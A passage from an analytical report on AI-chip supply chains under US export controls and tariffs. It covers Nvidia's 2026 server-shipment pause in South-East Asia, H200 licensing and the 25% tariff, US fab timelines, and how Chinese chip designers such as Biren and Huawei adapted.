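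Research on the tariffs shows production appearing in other countries, along with higher import prices. Alfaro and Chor (2023), in *Global Supply Chains: The Looming "Great Reallocation"*, found that China's share of US goods imports fell from about 21.6% in 2017 to 16.5% in 2022, while Vietnam's and Mexico's shares rose. Where China's share of a product fell by five percentage points, prices of imports from Vietnam rose by about 9.8% and from Mexico by about 3.2%. This doesn't prove that the shift raised prices, since buyers may also have chosen better versions of the product.

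Moving the last production step to another country can also leave the earlier steps where they were. Freund, Mattoo, Mulabdic and Ruta (2023), in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*, found that the countries replacing China in American imports were closely tied to Chinese supply chains and were buying more from China. A server plant in Thailand, for example, might use Chinese cables, heat sinks and power supplies. This is lawful under US export rules, which mostly concern what goes into China. It is often harmless too, but it becomes a problem if Beijing restricts exports of the parts.

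### When BIS restricts the new location

The November 2026 rule applied to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the places that server makers had been moving to. Seven days after it took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

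BIS chose these countries because chips sent to data centres there had reached Chinese companies, physically or by remote access. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The institute also forecast that about 75% of China's overseas AI computing would be in South-East Asia by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Server assembly had little to do with the decision, but the plants were in the same countries as the data centres.

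According to press reports, the pause stopped finished servers on their way to customers. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. None of the reports mentions modules on their way to a server plant. A firm that has just moved its assembly to Penang can still receive modules through ACM or the monthly report, and can still ship finished servers to the United States or Germany. The new licence requirement applies to servers sold to Malaysian-owned data centres.

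A plant that exports everything could keep operating under the rule, while one that sells 40% of its output locally could lose those sales until it gets licences. Nvidia can also hold back chips that the law allows it to ship, so a plant needs the supplier's agreement as well as BIS's permission.

The pause may have been broader than the rule required. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive servers with a monthly report, but the press reports don't distinguish American buyers from others. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) predicted disruption for American companies that planned to run AI in the region. Its example is Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that planned two Malaysian data centres for OpenAI's work and agreed to rent capacity to Meta. If Firmus isn't American-owned, it is unsettled whether an American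 tenant counts as the end user of its servers.

Nvidia also had reason to hold shipments while it gathered the customer information that the separate data-centre control requires. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres' existing contracts with their customers may not give operators this information. Rewriting those contracts could take longer than shipping the servers.

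New shipments already require a licence, while data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to get one. Several news reports merged the two rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that these data centres must have their licence when the period ends on 17 February 2027, so applying by then isn't enough. According to Engadget, one cloud executive complained, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution."

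According to The Independent Singapore, bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for Aolani, a Singaporean company that had planned to lease computing capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Lenders might be more willing to finance a server plant, because it can sell to other countries, but they would have the same doubts about a plant financed on forecasts of local demand.

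### What has happened since the pause

Nvidia hasn't publicly explained the pause. The Financial Times said it was unclear whether the pause was temporary. Indian Defense News calls it temporary and cites a person familiar with the matter who said there was a way to release the held orders but gave no date. One anonymous source in an unsigned article isn't enough to base a schedule on.

Thailand and Malaysia responded differently. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinize data centres that import advanced chips and warned that new projects without US approval might not be finished, according to The Thaiger. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in December that the government didn't know who was importing the chips and had asked Washington for a list, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list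 to enforce curbs*. He urged data-centre operators to continue with their projects because the restrictions covered only the most advanced chips. The restrictions would still affect a plant that makes Vera Rubin servers.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to shape the standard for "trusted AI data centres", according to The Standard's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, couldn't confirm that Nvidia had halted shipments. The State Department's praise doesn't change the licence requirement, which BIS sets, but a standard for trusted sites could later become a reason to exempt those sites.

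*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes how Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence, a system that reports the identity and location of its hardware, mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out accelerators. The system already covered more than 100,000 accelerators. The article also cites a Bloomberg report of Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the hardware to a Malaysian customer. Nvidia will probably ask server plants that sell to data centres in the region to track their products in a similar way.

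None of these accounts describes held shipments starting again.

### Choosing a site

The first questions for a planner are whether chips can enter the country for manufacturing and whether finished products can leave it. The next table gives the answers for server plants building current Nvidia products, assuming no customer is Chinese-owned or provides significant computing power to Chinese companies.

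| Plant | Modules coming in | Servers sold to a local company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, any permitted owner | No licence | No licence | The same events could stop chips, packaging and assembly |
| Mexico, any permitted owner | No licence | No licence | Depends on US trade terms with Mexico |
| Malaysia, American-owned | Monthly report | Licence, unless the buyer is American | BIS could narrow the reporting route |
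| Malaysia, Taiwanese-owned | ACM | Licence, unless the buyer is American | BIS could withdraw ACM |
| Shanghai, American-owned | Licence, probably refused | Licence, probably refused | Already restricted |

Passing the check today isn't enough, since Malaysia would have passed it in October 2026. Belonging to a favorable country group under the EAR doesn't guarantee much either. BIS added Singapore to the list in November even though it belongs to A:6, one of the groups of closer partners.

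The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. To judge where BIS might act next, a firm comparing sites should look at how much computing power each country's data centres rent to Chinese companies, whether its customs service knows who imports accelerators, and how its government has responded to American requests for checks. Malaysia's request for a list of importers suggests that its customs service may not know who they are, but it is a fairly good sign of the government's willingness to cooperate with American checks.

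The answers can go into a rough estimate of cost. Let *p* be the chance each year that BIS restricts the site in a way that forces another move, and *C* the cost of that second move, including delayed sales. Over *n* years:

expected cost = first move + (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) × *C*

Suppose site A costs $40 million to set up and has a 10% yearly risk of a forced move, while site B costs $60 million and has a 2% risk. Over five years, the chance of a forced move is about 41% at A and 10% at B. If a second move costs $150 million, the expected total cost is about $101 million for A and $74 million for B. Site A is better only if a second move costs less than about $64 million. The risks are guesses, but a firm that won't estimate them is in effect treating both as zero, and will choose A.

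The site should also have substitute suppliers of boards, cables and cooling within a day's transport, and it needs spare power for rack tests. The firm should check who owns the building and the manufacturer, since a later sale of either could end the plant's access to ACM or the American reporting route.

Contracts can limit the damage if a chip company moves work to a country that later faces restrictions. The company can lease its test machines to the plant instead of selling them, keep ownership of the modules it sends, and require the manufacturer to keep a second plant qualified in another country. It can send the second plant a small regular order, perhaps 5% of volume, to keep the staff and test programs current. Those orders have to start before a restriction takes effect, because afterwards the first plant may not be allowed to receive the chips needed to compare the two plants.

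## Moving production and testing to the United States

A chip that travels between two American plants never leaves the country, so it needs no export licence, and BIS can't disrupt the shipment by restricting a new destination. No foreign site offers that protection. Rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign employees still apply, and they matter because TSMC has brought many engineers from Taiwan to Arizona. Finished chips sold abroad also need the same checks wherever the foundry is.

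### What an American plant replaces

The next table repeats the earlier estimate of how losing every Taiwanese source would affect production of a rack like Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, but for a firm that already has some of the work done in the United States. The new estimate applies if the American plants are qualified and have enough capacity for all the firm's racks.

| Work already in the United States | Racks stop after | First new racks | Weeks without output |
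|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 116 weeks | 110 |
| Processor wafers | 6 weeks | 58 weeks | 52 |
| Processor wafers and packaging | 6 weeks | 30 weeks | 24 |
| Packaging and testing | 17 weeks | 116 weeks | 99 |
| All three | No stop | | 0 |

Moving only wafer production to the United States saves the most time, because a new source of wafers takes the longest to set up. But it doesn't delay the stoppage, because the firm still runs out of tested chips first. Moving only packaging and testing gives the firm more warning but saves just 11 weeks.

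None of these moves reduces the need for film, glass cloth and memory from Japan and South Korea, and losing the Japanese sources would still cause an 80-week delay.

### American plants and their dates

In May 2020 TSMC announced an Arizona plant that would make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometre process from 2024. In July 2023 it delayed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, but it began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, on a slightly better 4-nanometre process. Other projects have slipped further. The table's last column gives what the companies had announced by early 2026.

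| Plant | First date given | Later date or status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab, 4nm | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab, 3nm | 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab, 2nm and finer | By 2030 | Under construction since April 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2026, on a 2nm process |
| Amkor packaging, Arizona | 2025 to 2026 | Early 2028, at a larger site |
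| TSMC packaging, Arizona | None | Applying for permits in January 2026 |
| SK Hynix HBM packaging, Indiana | Second half of 2028 | No change announced |

TSMC expects its first two Arizona fabs together to make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. That is less than a third of its worldwide target for 3-nanometre wafers alone. It expects the six fabs it has announced in Arizona to provide about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and finer once all are built, but it hasn't given a date for the last ones.

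SK Hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana using memory dies that it makes in South Korea, so the plant will reduce dependence on Korea but not end it. Micron is building a memory fab in Idaho and expects its first wafers in 2027. It plans to package HBM in the United States later.

Server assembly is the easiest step to move to the United States because it needs floor space and electricity more than rare machinery. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build its systems in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, with volume production rising over the following 12 to 15 months, to about mid-2026. Nvidia valued its planned American output at up to $500 billion over four years but didn't say how many racks that would include.

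Production of less visible inputs is moving too. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank wafers, can make about 300,000 large wafers a month in the first phase of its new Texas plant, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese press report. It also has a ten-year contract with Micron. According to the same report, Intel and Taiwan's UMC are expected to start volume production on a joint 12-nanometre process in 2027, which could supply some of the simpler chips on a server board.

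### One wafer from Arizona

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made at the Phoenix plant. Blackwell wafers made there still have to go to Asia.

1. TSMC prints the processor dies in Phoenix.
2. The wafer flies to Taiwan, because no plant in the United States does TSMC's CoWoS packaging in volume.
3. TSMC packages the good dies there with memory from South Korea, and a test house checks the packages.
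4. The packages go to a board plant and then to a server plant, which may be in Texas.

According to the companies' schedules, step 2 will remain until at least early 2028, when Amkor plans to start packaging in Arizona. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses a different method, so engineers would have to redesign a CoWoS product to be packaged there.

Moving only the fab to the United States adds border crossings. A wafer that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan crosses no border until it is a finished chip, while one made in Phoenix is exported for packaging and comes back later. This export is routine for Nvidia, an approved designer. A start-up without approved or authorized status would probably need a licence to send its large AI dies from Phoenix to a packager in Taiwan, which it hoped to avoid by choosing an American fab.

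The Phoenix plant can't make the main processor for Nvidia's Vera Rubin either. TSMC makes those dies on its 3-nanometre process, which it will bring to Arizona with its second fab in 2027.

Packaging capacity also has to match the fab's output. If 40 of the 60 H100-sized dies on each wafer are good and a CoWoS wafer holds about 30 packages, each processor wafer needs about 1.3 CoWoS wafers. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month, all for accelerators, would then need about 27,000 CoWoS wafers a month, roughly a fifth of the worldwide capacity TSMC is aiming for. The real need is smaller because Apple and AMD also use the Phoenix plant, but a modest packaging line in Arizona wouldn't keep all of the fab's accelerator dies in the country.

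### The H200's compulsory stop

Engineers choose most stops on a chip's route, but a regulation determined one of the stops for the H200, Nvidia's version of the H100 with more and faster memory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the direct route to a Chinese customer would be across the Taiwan Strait.

Under a January 2026 rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chips made abroad must in practice pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS reviews licence applications case by case only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. It still presumes denial for reexports from other countries and for exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Taiwanese-made H200 must therefore clear US customs and wait while an American laboratory tests a sample before it can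 be exported under a licence.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure covers all the memory chips the processor reads directly, inside or outside the package. The table applies these limits. It also includes the performance bands of the import tariff that President Trump announced the day after BIS released the rule, as given in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The chip figures are rounded.

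| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January limits? | Within a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

AMD's chip passes with less than 1% to spare, so BIS probably drew the line around the two products it meant to allow.

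The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the work there. It can't be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country, or have a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal. It checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. It may test a sample from each batch, and BIS doesn't set the sample size. If a laboratory picks 299 chips at random and none exceeds the declared figures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips in the batch do.

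King Yuan Electronics, Nvidia's usual test house, can't do this testing because it is Taiwanese. It is less clear whether ISE Labs in California can. ISE Labs is an American test company owned by Taiwan's ASE, and Taiwanese ownership alone doesn't disqualify it. But a laboratory may not benefit from the export except through its testing fee, and ASE's group also packages chips for Nvidia. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Case-by-case review then stops for the laboratory's customers until they name another, so it helps for an exporter to have a second laboratory ready.

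BIS caps the total TPP of a product that a company sends to China and Macau at half the TPP of the same product it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts from the product's first American shipment to the date of the application. If a company has sold 400,000 units in the United States, it can send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The cap stops growing once American buyers move on to a newer chip, and it would be zero for a chip designed only for China.

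The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that the exports won't delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that production for China won't divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Nvidia makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related TSMC processes, so when those lines are full, almost any new H200 wafer takes the place of a Blackwell wafer. Applicants can certify this much more easily for chips that already exist. The certification covers foundry capacity but doesn't mention HBM, which has been just as scarce.

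The applicant also has to describe the buyer's security and customer checks and list remote users from China and seven other places. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, published a week after the November 2026 rule took effect, still describes H200 licensing as case by case.

### The 25% import tariff

The stop in the United States also lets the government collect money. In December 2025 Trump said that the United States would receive 25% of H200 sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

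*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of Trump's proclamation, sets a 25% duty on the value of covered goods from 15 January 2026. Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation doesn't allow it. The importer of an H200 valued at an assumed $30,000 would pay $7,500 and couldn't reclaim it after re-exporting the chip.

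Companies probably can't avoid the duty by testing chips in a foreign trade zone, an area that customs law treats as outside the country for duty purposes. BIS requires the test to take place in "the customs territory of the United States", so the chips have to leave the zone first.

The proclamation exempts imports for these uses:

- American data centres
- repairs or replacements performed in the United States
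- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer products and civil industrial uses outside data centres
- the American public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add other exceptions. The repair and research exceptions matter most for a chip programme, because without them a firm would pay duty each time it brought a sample or a faulty module into the United States.

| Import into the United States | Tariff |
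|---|---|
| H200-class samples for an American laboratory | None, research exception |
| Faulty H200 module from Thailand for repair in Texas | None, repair exception |
| H200 servers for a new 150-megawatt AI data centre | None, data-centre exception |
| H200 servers for a bank's 5-megawatt server room | 25%, unless another exception fits |
| H200s for testing and resale to China | 25%, no refund |
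| H200s for resale from California to Germany | 25%, no refund |
| Blackwell or Vera Rubin racks | None, outside the bands |

The bank's problem comes from the definition of a data centre, which Mayer Brown gives as a site with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. That is enough power for about 60,000 accelerators, if an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and cooling and other losses add 30%. The German sale shows that the tariff isn't limited to China, and it could surprise distributors who keep stock in the United States for foreign customers.

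Most AI servers sold in 2026 contain chips too fast for either tariff band, so they would escape the duty even without the data-centre exception. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) probably gives the exception too much credit for the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. A wider tariff is a larger risk to importers than the loss of the exception.

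### Later changes to the tariff

The proclamation required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The government hadn't published the report by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A second phase is planned after trade negotiations, with higher duties on chips in general and relief for companies that invest in American production. Lutnick repeated that plan in September (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

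Taiwan has negotiated terms for that phase. According to the Taiwanese cabinet, as cited by 聯合新聞網, chips within a quota will enter duty-free and the duty on the rest will be at most 15%. At the end of November the United States still hadn't announced the general rate.

On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed separate duties on goods from 14 economies. Chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment are exempt, except that technology from China could be charged up to 10% more. Some parts for chip-testing machines aren't exempt, and Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* names Teradyne and Advantest among the makers that could be affected. A firm planning a US test line may want to price those parts with and without the duty. The government is taking comments until 5 January 2027 and has until 11 March to decide.

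### From approval to delivery

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that from December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. That is about a quarter of the requested volume, a high share given that BIS's default until January was to refuse such sales.

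The approved chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000, together 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to China's military, but being on that list doesn't by itself bar a company from receiving a licensed chip.

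The approvals are hard to reconcile with the 50% cap. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists AMD approvals of about 75,000 chips each for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi. To ship all 225,000, AMD would need to have sold about 450,000 MI325X chips in the United States. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so outsiders can't tell whether it sold that many.

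Deliveries came much more slowly:

| Date | What had reached China |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Nothing, though about 10 companies had clearance to buy H200s |
| July | "Very few" chips, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, in Outlook India's paraphrase |
| August | First H200 shipments, with no data-centre revenue from China in Nvidia's forecast |
| August to October | $2.4 billion of licensed Nvidia products sold |
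| November | Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them |

The August entry comes from *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express) notes that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed product of the H100's generation. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved by May. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter.

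Beijing was the main obstacle. In January, Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies to buy them only if necessary. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that, by July, Chinese officials were telling companies they could buy limited quantities for training models, while using Chinese processors to run them. The total might be under 200,000 chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

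Those 600,000 chips should already have had American licences, since exports to Hong Kong need the same licences as exports to the mainland. At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia recorded in the quarter, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sold. If they came through the United States, as the January rule requires, somebody has also paid the tariff on them and won't get it back if Beijing never lets them in.

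Chinese buyers want the chips. CNA reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China in October, three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why shipments had stopped. A chip firm that bases its plans on a US licence for China should expect to sell only what Beijing allows in, and avoid importing a large batch for testing before the buyer has Chinese permission.

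### Weighing security against cost

The proclamation's case for American production rests on the Commerce Secretary's finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. That figure covers every kind of chip, from car parts to processors, so it is a poor measure of the risk to accelerators. The case is stronger for accelerators, because TSMC made nearly all of its most advanced chips in Taiwan until late 2024. The table at the start of this section gives a better idea of how much time American wafers could save, although its week counts are assumptions.

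Estimates of the extra cost differ widely because they measure different things:

- Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50% more than in Taiwan.
- TSMC's finance chief said in 2023 that constructing the building could cost four to five times as much. The machines inside cost far more than the building and have similar prices everywhere.
- Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost her company between 5% and 20% more.
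- TSMC expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later.

Su's figure is the most useful to a chip designer because it is what a customer pays. The premium is small relative to an accelerator's price. If a wafer costs $18,000 and yields 40 good dies, each die costs $450. A 20% premium adds $90, or 0.3% of the price of a chip that sells for $30,000. Chang's 50% would add $225. A maker of $20 chips would find the same percentages much harder to absorb.

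In the table, American wafers shorten the interruption from a Taiwanese cut-off by 58 weeks, or about 1.1 years of sales. If the premium is 0.3% of sales, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of such a cut-off is above about 0.27%, or 1 in 370. With Chang's premium, the threshold is about 1 in 150. The calculation overstates the benefit because it counts lost sales instead of lost profit. It also assumes that the firm could find new packaging within a year, when every other chip company would be looking for it too. If packaging took as long to replace as wafers, the American fab would not shorten the interruption.

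Scale is therefore a better objection than price. Phoenix can't make 3-nanometre chips until 2027, the first large packaging plant is due in 2028, and tariffs won't speed up either by much. Tariffs could instead slow the companies that buy the chips. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that represents large technology companies, estimates that applying the 25% duty to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity, according to Stan's article on the tariff. These estimates are probably high because the group's members would pay the duty, but some loss is plausible because companies can build a data centre in another country more easily than a foundry.

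A firm that is mainly worried about export rules can get most of the benefit without waiting for these plants by keeping bring-up, debugging and failure analysis in American laboratories, where samples move without licences and enter free of the tariff. Ordering wafers from Phoenix helps mainly in a Taiwan crisis, and a firm that does this should also reserve packaging outside Taiwan, probably at Amkor's plants in South Korea until 2028.

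## Replacing a foreign supplier that has been cut off

Companies that order wafers from TSMC's Phoenix plant still have TSMC as a supplier, but Chinese designers of AI accelerators can no longer use it for their fastest chips. They have also lost South Korean memory and TSMC's advanced packaging. Opening an office in another country doesn't help them, because the export rules also depend on where a company is headquartered. They have had five possible responses, and some designers have combined several.

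| Response | What the designer keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the chip to fall below the control threshold | The foreign foundry | Performance, and BIS can move the threshold |
| Use an older process | A foreign foundry, if the designer isn't on the Entity List | Larger chips that use more power |
| Build stock before a rule takes effect | The existing design | Cash, and the stock runs out |
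| Move to a domestic foundry | The product line | A new layout, new masks and fewer good dies per wafer |
| Join many weaker chips | Total computing power | Electricity, networking and extra memory |

### Biren's slower chip

Biren, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2019, announced its BR100 accelerator in August 2022. The chip used TSMC's 7-nanometre process, CoWoS packaging and up to 64 gigabytes of HBM, according to Peddie in *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*. Biren therefore depended on foreign companies to make the processor and memory and to assemble the package. TechInsights' *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* rated the BR100 about as fast as the H100 on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Biren planned to start volume production of a smaller card and send out BR100 samples in the last quarter of 2022.

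On 7 October 2022, BIS began to control chips above a set computing performance that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip* cited early reports that TSMC and the Chinese startup Biren had concluded that the chips fell below the limit. TSMC still suspended production. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported on 25 October that the foundry had not yet decided whether the rule applied. Whether a designer in this position can get its chips made depends on how cautious its foundry is as well as on the law.

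Biren responded by cutting the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, 4% under the limit, in the hope that TSMC could then make the chip, according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which relays the Financial Times. A Biren engineer told the newspaper that there were several ways to calculate the rate. The result depended on which connections were counted, and Peddie gives 2.3 terabytes per second, nearly four times the limit, for one set of the chip's interfaces.

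The redesign could have worked for a year at most, because in October 2023 BIS stopped using the transfer rate and adopted its current thresholds. If the BR100 matched the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic, its TPP was close to 15,800, and Biren would have had to cut its speed by more than two-thirds to get below 4,800.

### When the company itself is listed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put Biren and Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics processors, on the Entity List on 17 October 2023. Its *Entity List Additions* (2023) names seven Biren companies, three Moore Threads companies and three others. BIS reviews licence applications to supply them under a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also covers foreign-made goods that fall under a version of the foreign direct product rule for listed companies. Goods already on their way had until 16 November to arrive.

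A listed designer can't solve this problem by redesigning its chip, because the licence requirement no longer depends on the chip. The designer needs a licence to get a slow chip from TSMC as well as a fast one, and to get American test equipment or design software. It also loses the option of using an older process at a foreign foundry.

Biren survived, but on a small scale. Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* reported that it planned to lay off a third of its staff after TSMC stopped work. Caixin Global's *Cash Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025) lists three AI chips launched between 2023 and 2025 and a fourth due in 2026. Biren's revenue rose from 500,000 yuan in 2022 to 337 million yuan (about $47 million) in 2024. For the first half of 2025, Caixin Global gives 589 million yuan and eWeek's *AI Chipmaker Biren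 Aims For $623M Hong Kong IPO* gives 58.9 million. One of these is probably a conversion error, since they differ by exactly a factor of ten. The lower figure fits better with research spending of more than six times revenue.

These accounts can't show how much of Biren's slow start came from losing TSMC. A three-year-old company selling its first accelerator would have struggled to compete with Nvidia's software anyway.

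### TSMC's halt in late 2024

Two years after suspending Biren's orders, TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would halt production of their most advanced chips from 13 November 2024, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. The halt covered designs made on processes of 7 nanometres or finer, and TSMC needed explicit US permission to resume production for any customer. The Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to China after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei system.

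Alibaba and Baidu lost their supplier because of another customer's order. A chip designer can follow every rule and still lose capacity if its foundry can no longer tell which of its customers are lawful.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 extended the problem to 16-nanometre chips. Without a licence, unlisted Chinese designers are now mostly limited to 28-nanometre and older processes at foreign foundries. These processes are adequate for many industrial chips but not for an accelerator as large as the H100, because the same circuits take up several times the area.

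Alibaba has since found another way to get its chips made. It says it has supplied 560,000 of its Zhenwu accelerators in total, according to Arise News' *Alibaba unveils powerful new AI chip*, but that figure may include chips that TSMC made before the halt.

### Huawei's move to a Chinese foundry

Huawei's best AI accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. A teardown found that it contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. TSMC had made the dies for an intermediary. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in stock, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Each 910C uses two, so the stock would make about 1.45 million of them at most.

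In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that stock to last about nine more months. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Its best process in volume production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

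Huawei also made the dies smaller. The 910C has two of about 665 square millimetres and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the reason is yield, the share of dies that work, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Epoch AI offers an illustration: if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects implies this yield for a die of any area:

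yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

| | Ascend 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Yield on this assumption | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Good silicon per wafer | About 9,400 mm² | About 20,000 mm² |

The smaller die more than doubles the useful silicon from each wafer. But each chip has less silicon, and the 950 runs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the H100's speed. By stated specifications, the BR100 that Biren announced in 2022 was about twice as fast as Huawei's 2026 flagship.

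SMIC can probably make enough wafers for this design. To make 1.5 million chips with two dies each, Huawei needs 3 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes about 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even if the yield were a third of what is assumed here, Huawei would need only a quarter of that capacity. Phone chips and other designers compete for the same lines, but another component runs out before wafers do.

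### The December 2024 memory control

On 2 December 2024 BIS added HBM to the AI chip entry on its control list, and exporters had to comply from 31 December. The control applied to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. BIS said advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters because a model writes text one fragment at a time and reads most of its weights again for each one. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second can supply them 50 times a second, while memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second can supply them only 20 times. A faster processor doesn't help, because it would spend more of its time waiting. Processing the user's request, which happens before the model starts writing, needs much less memory traffic for each calculation.

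HBM also limits how many chips a company can finish:

finished chips = good HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

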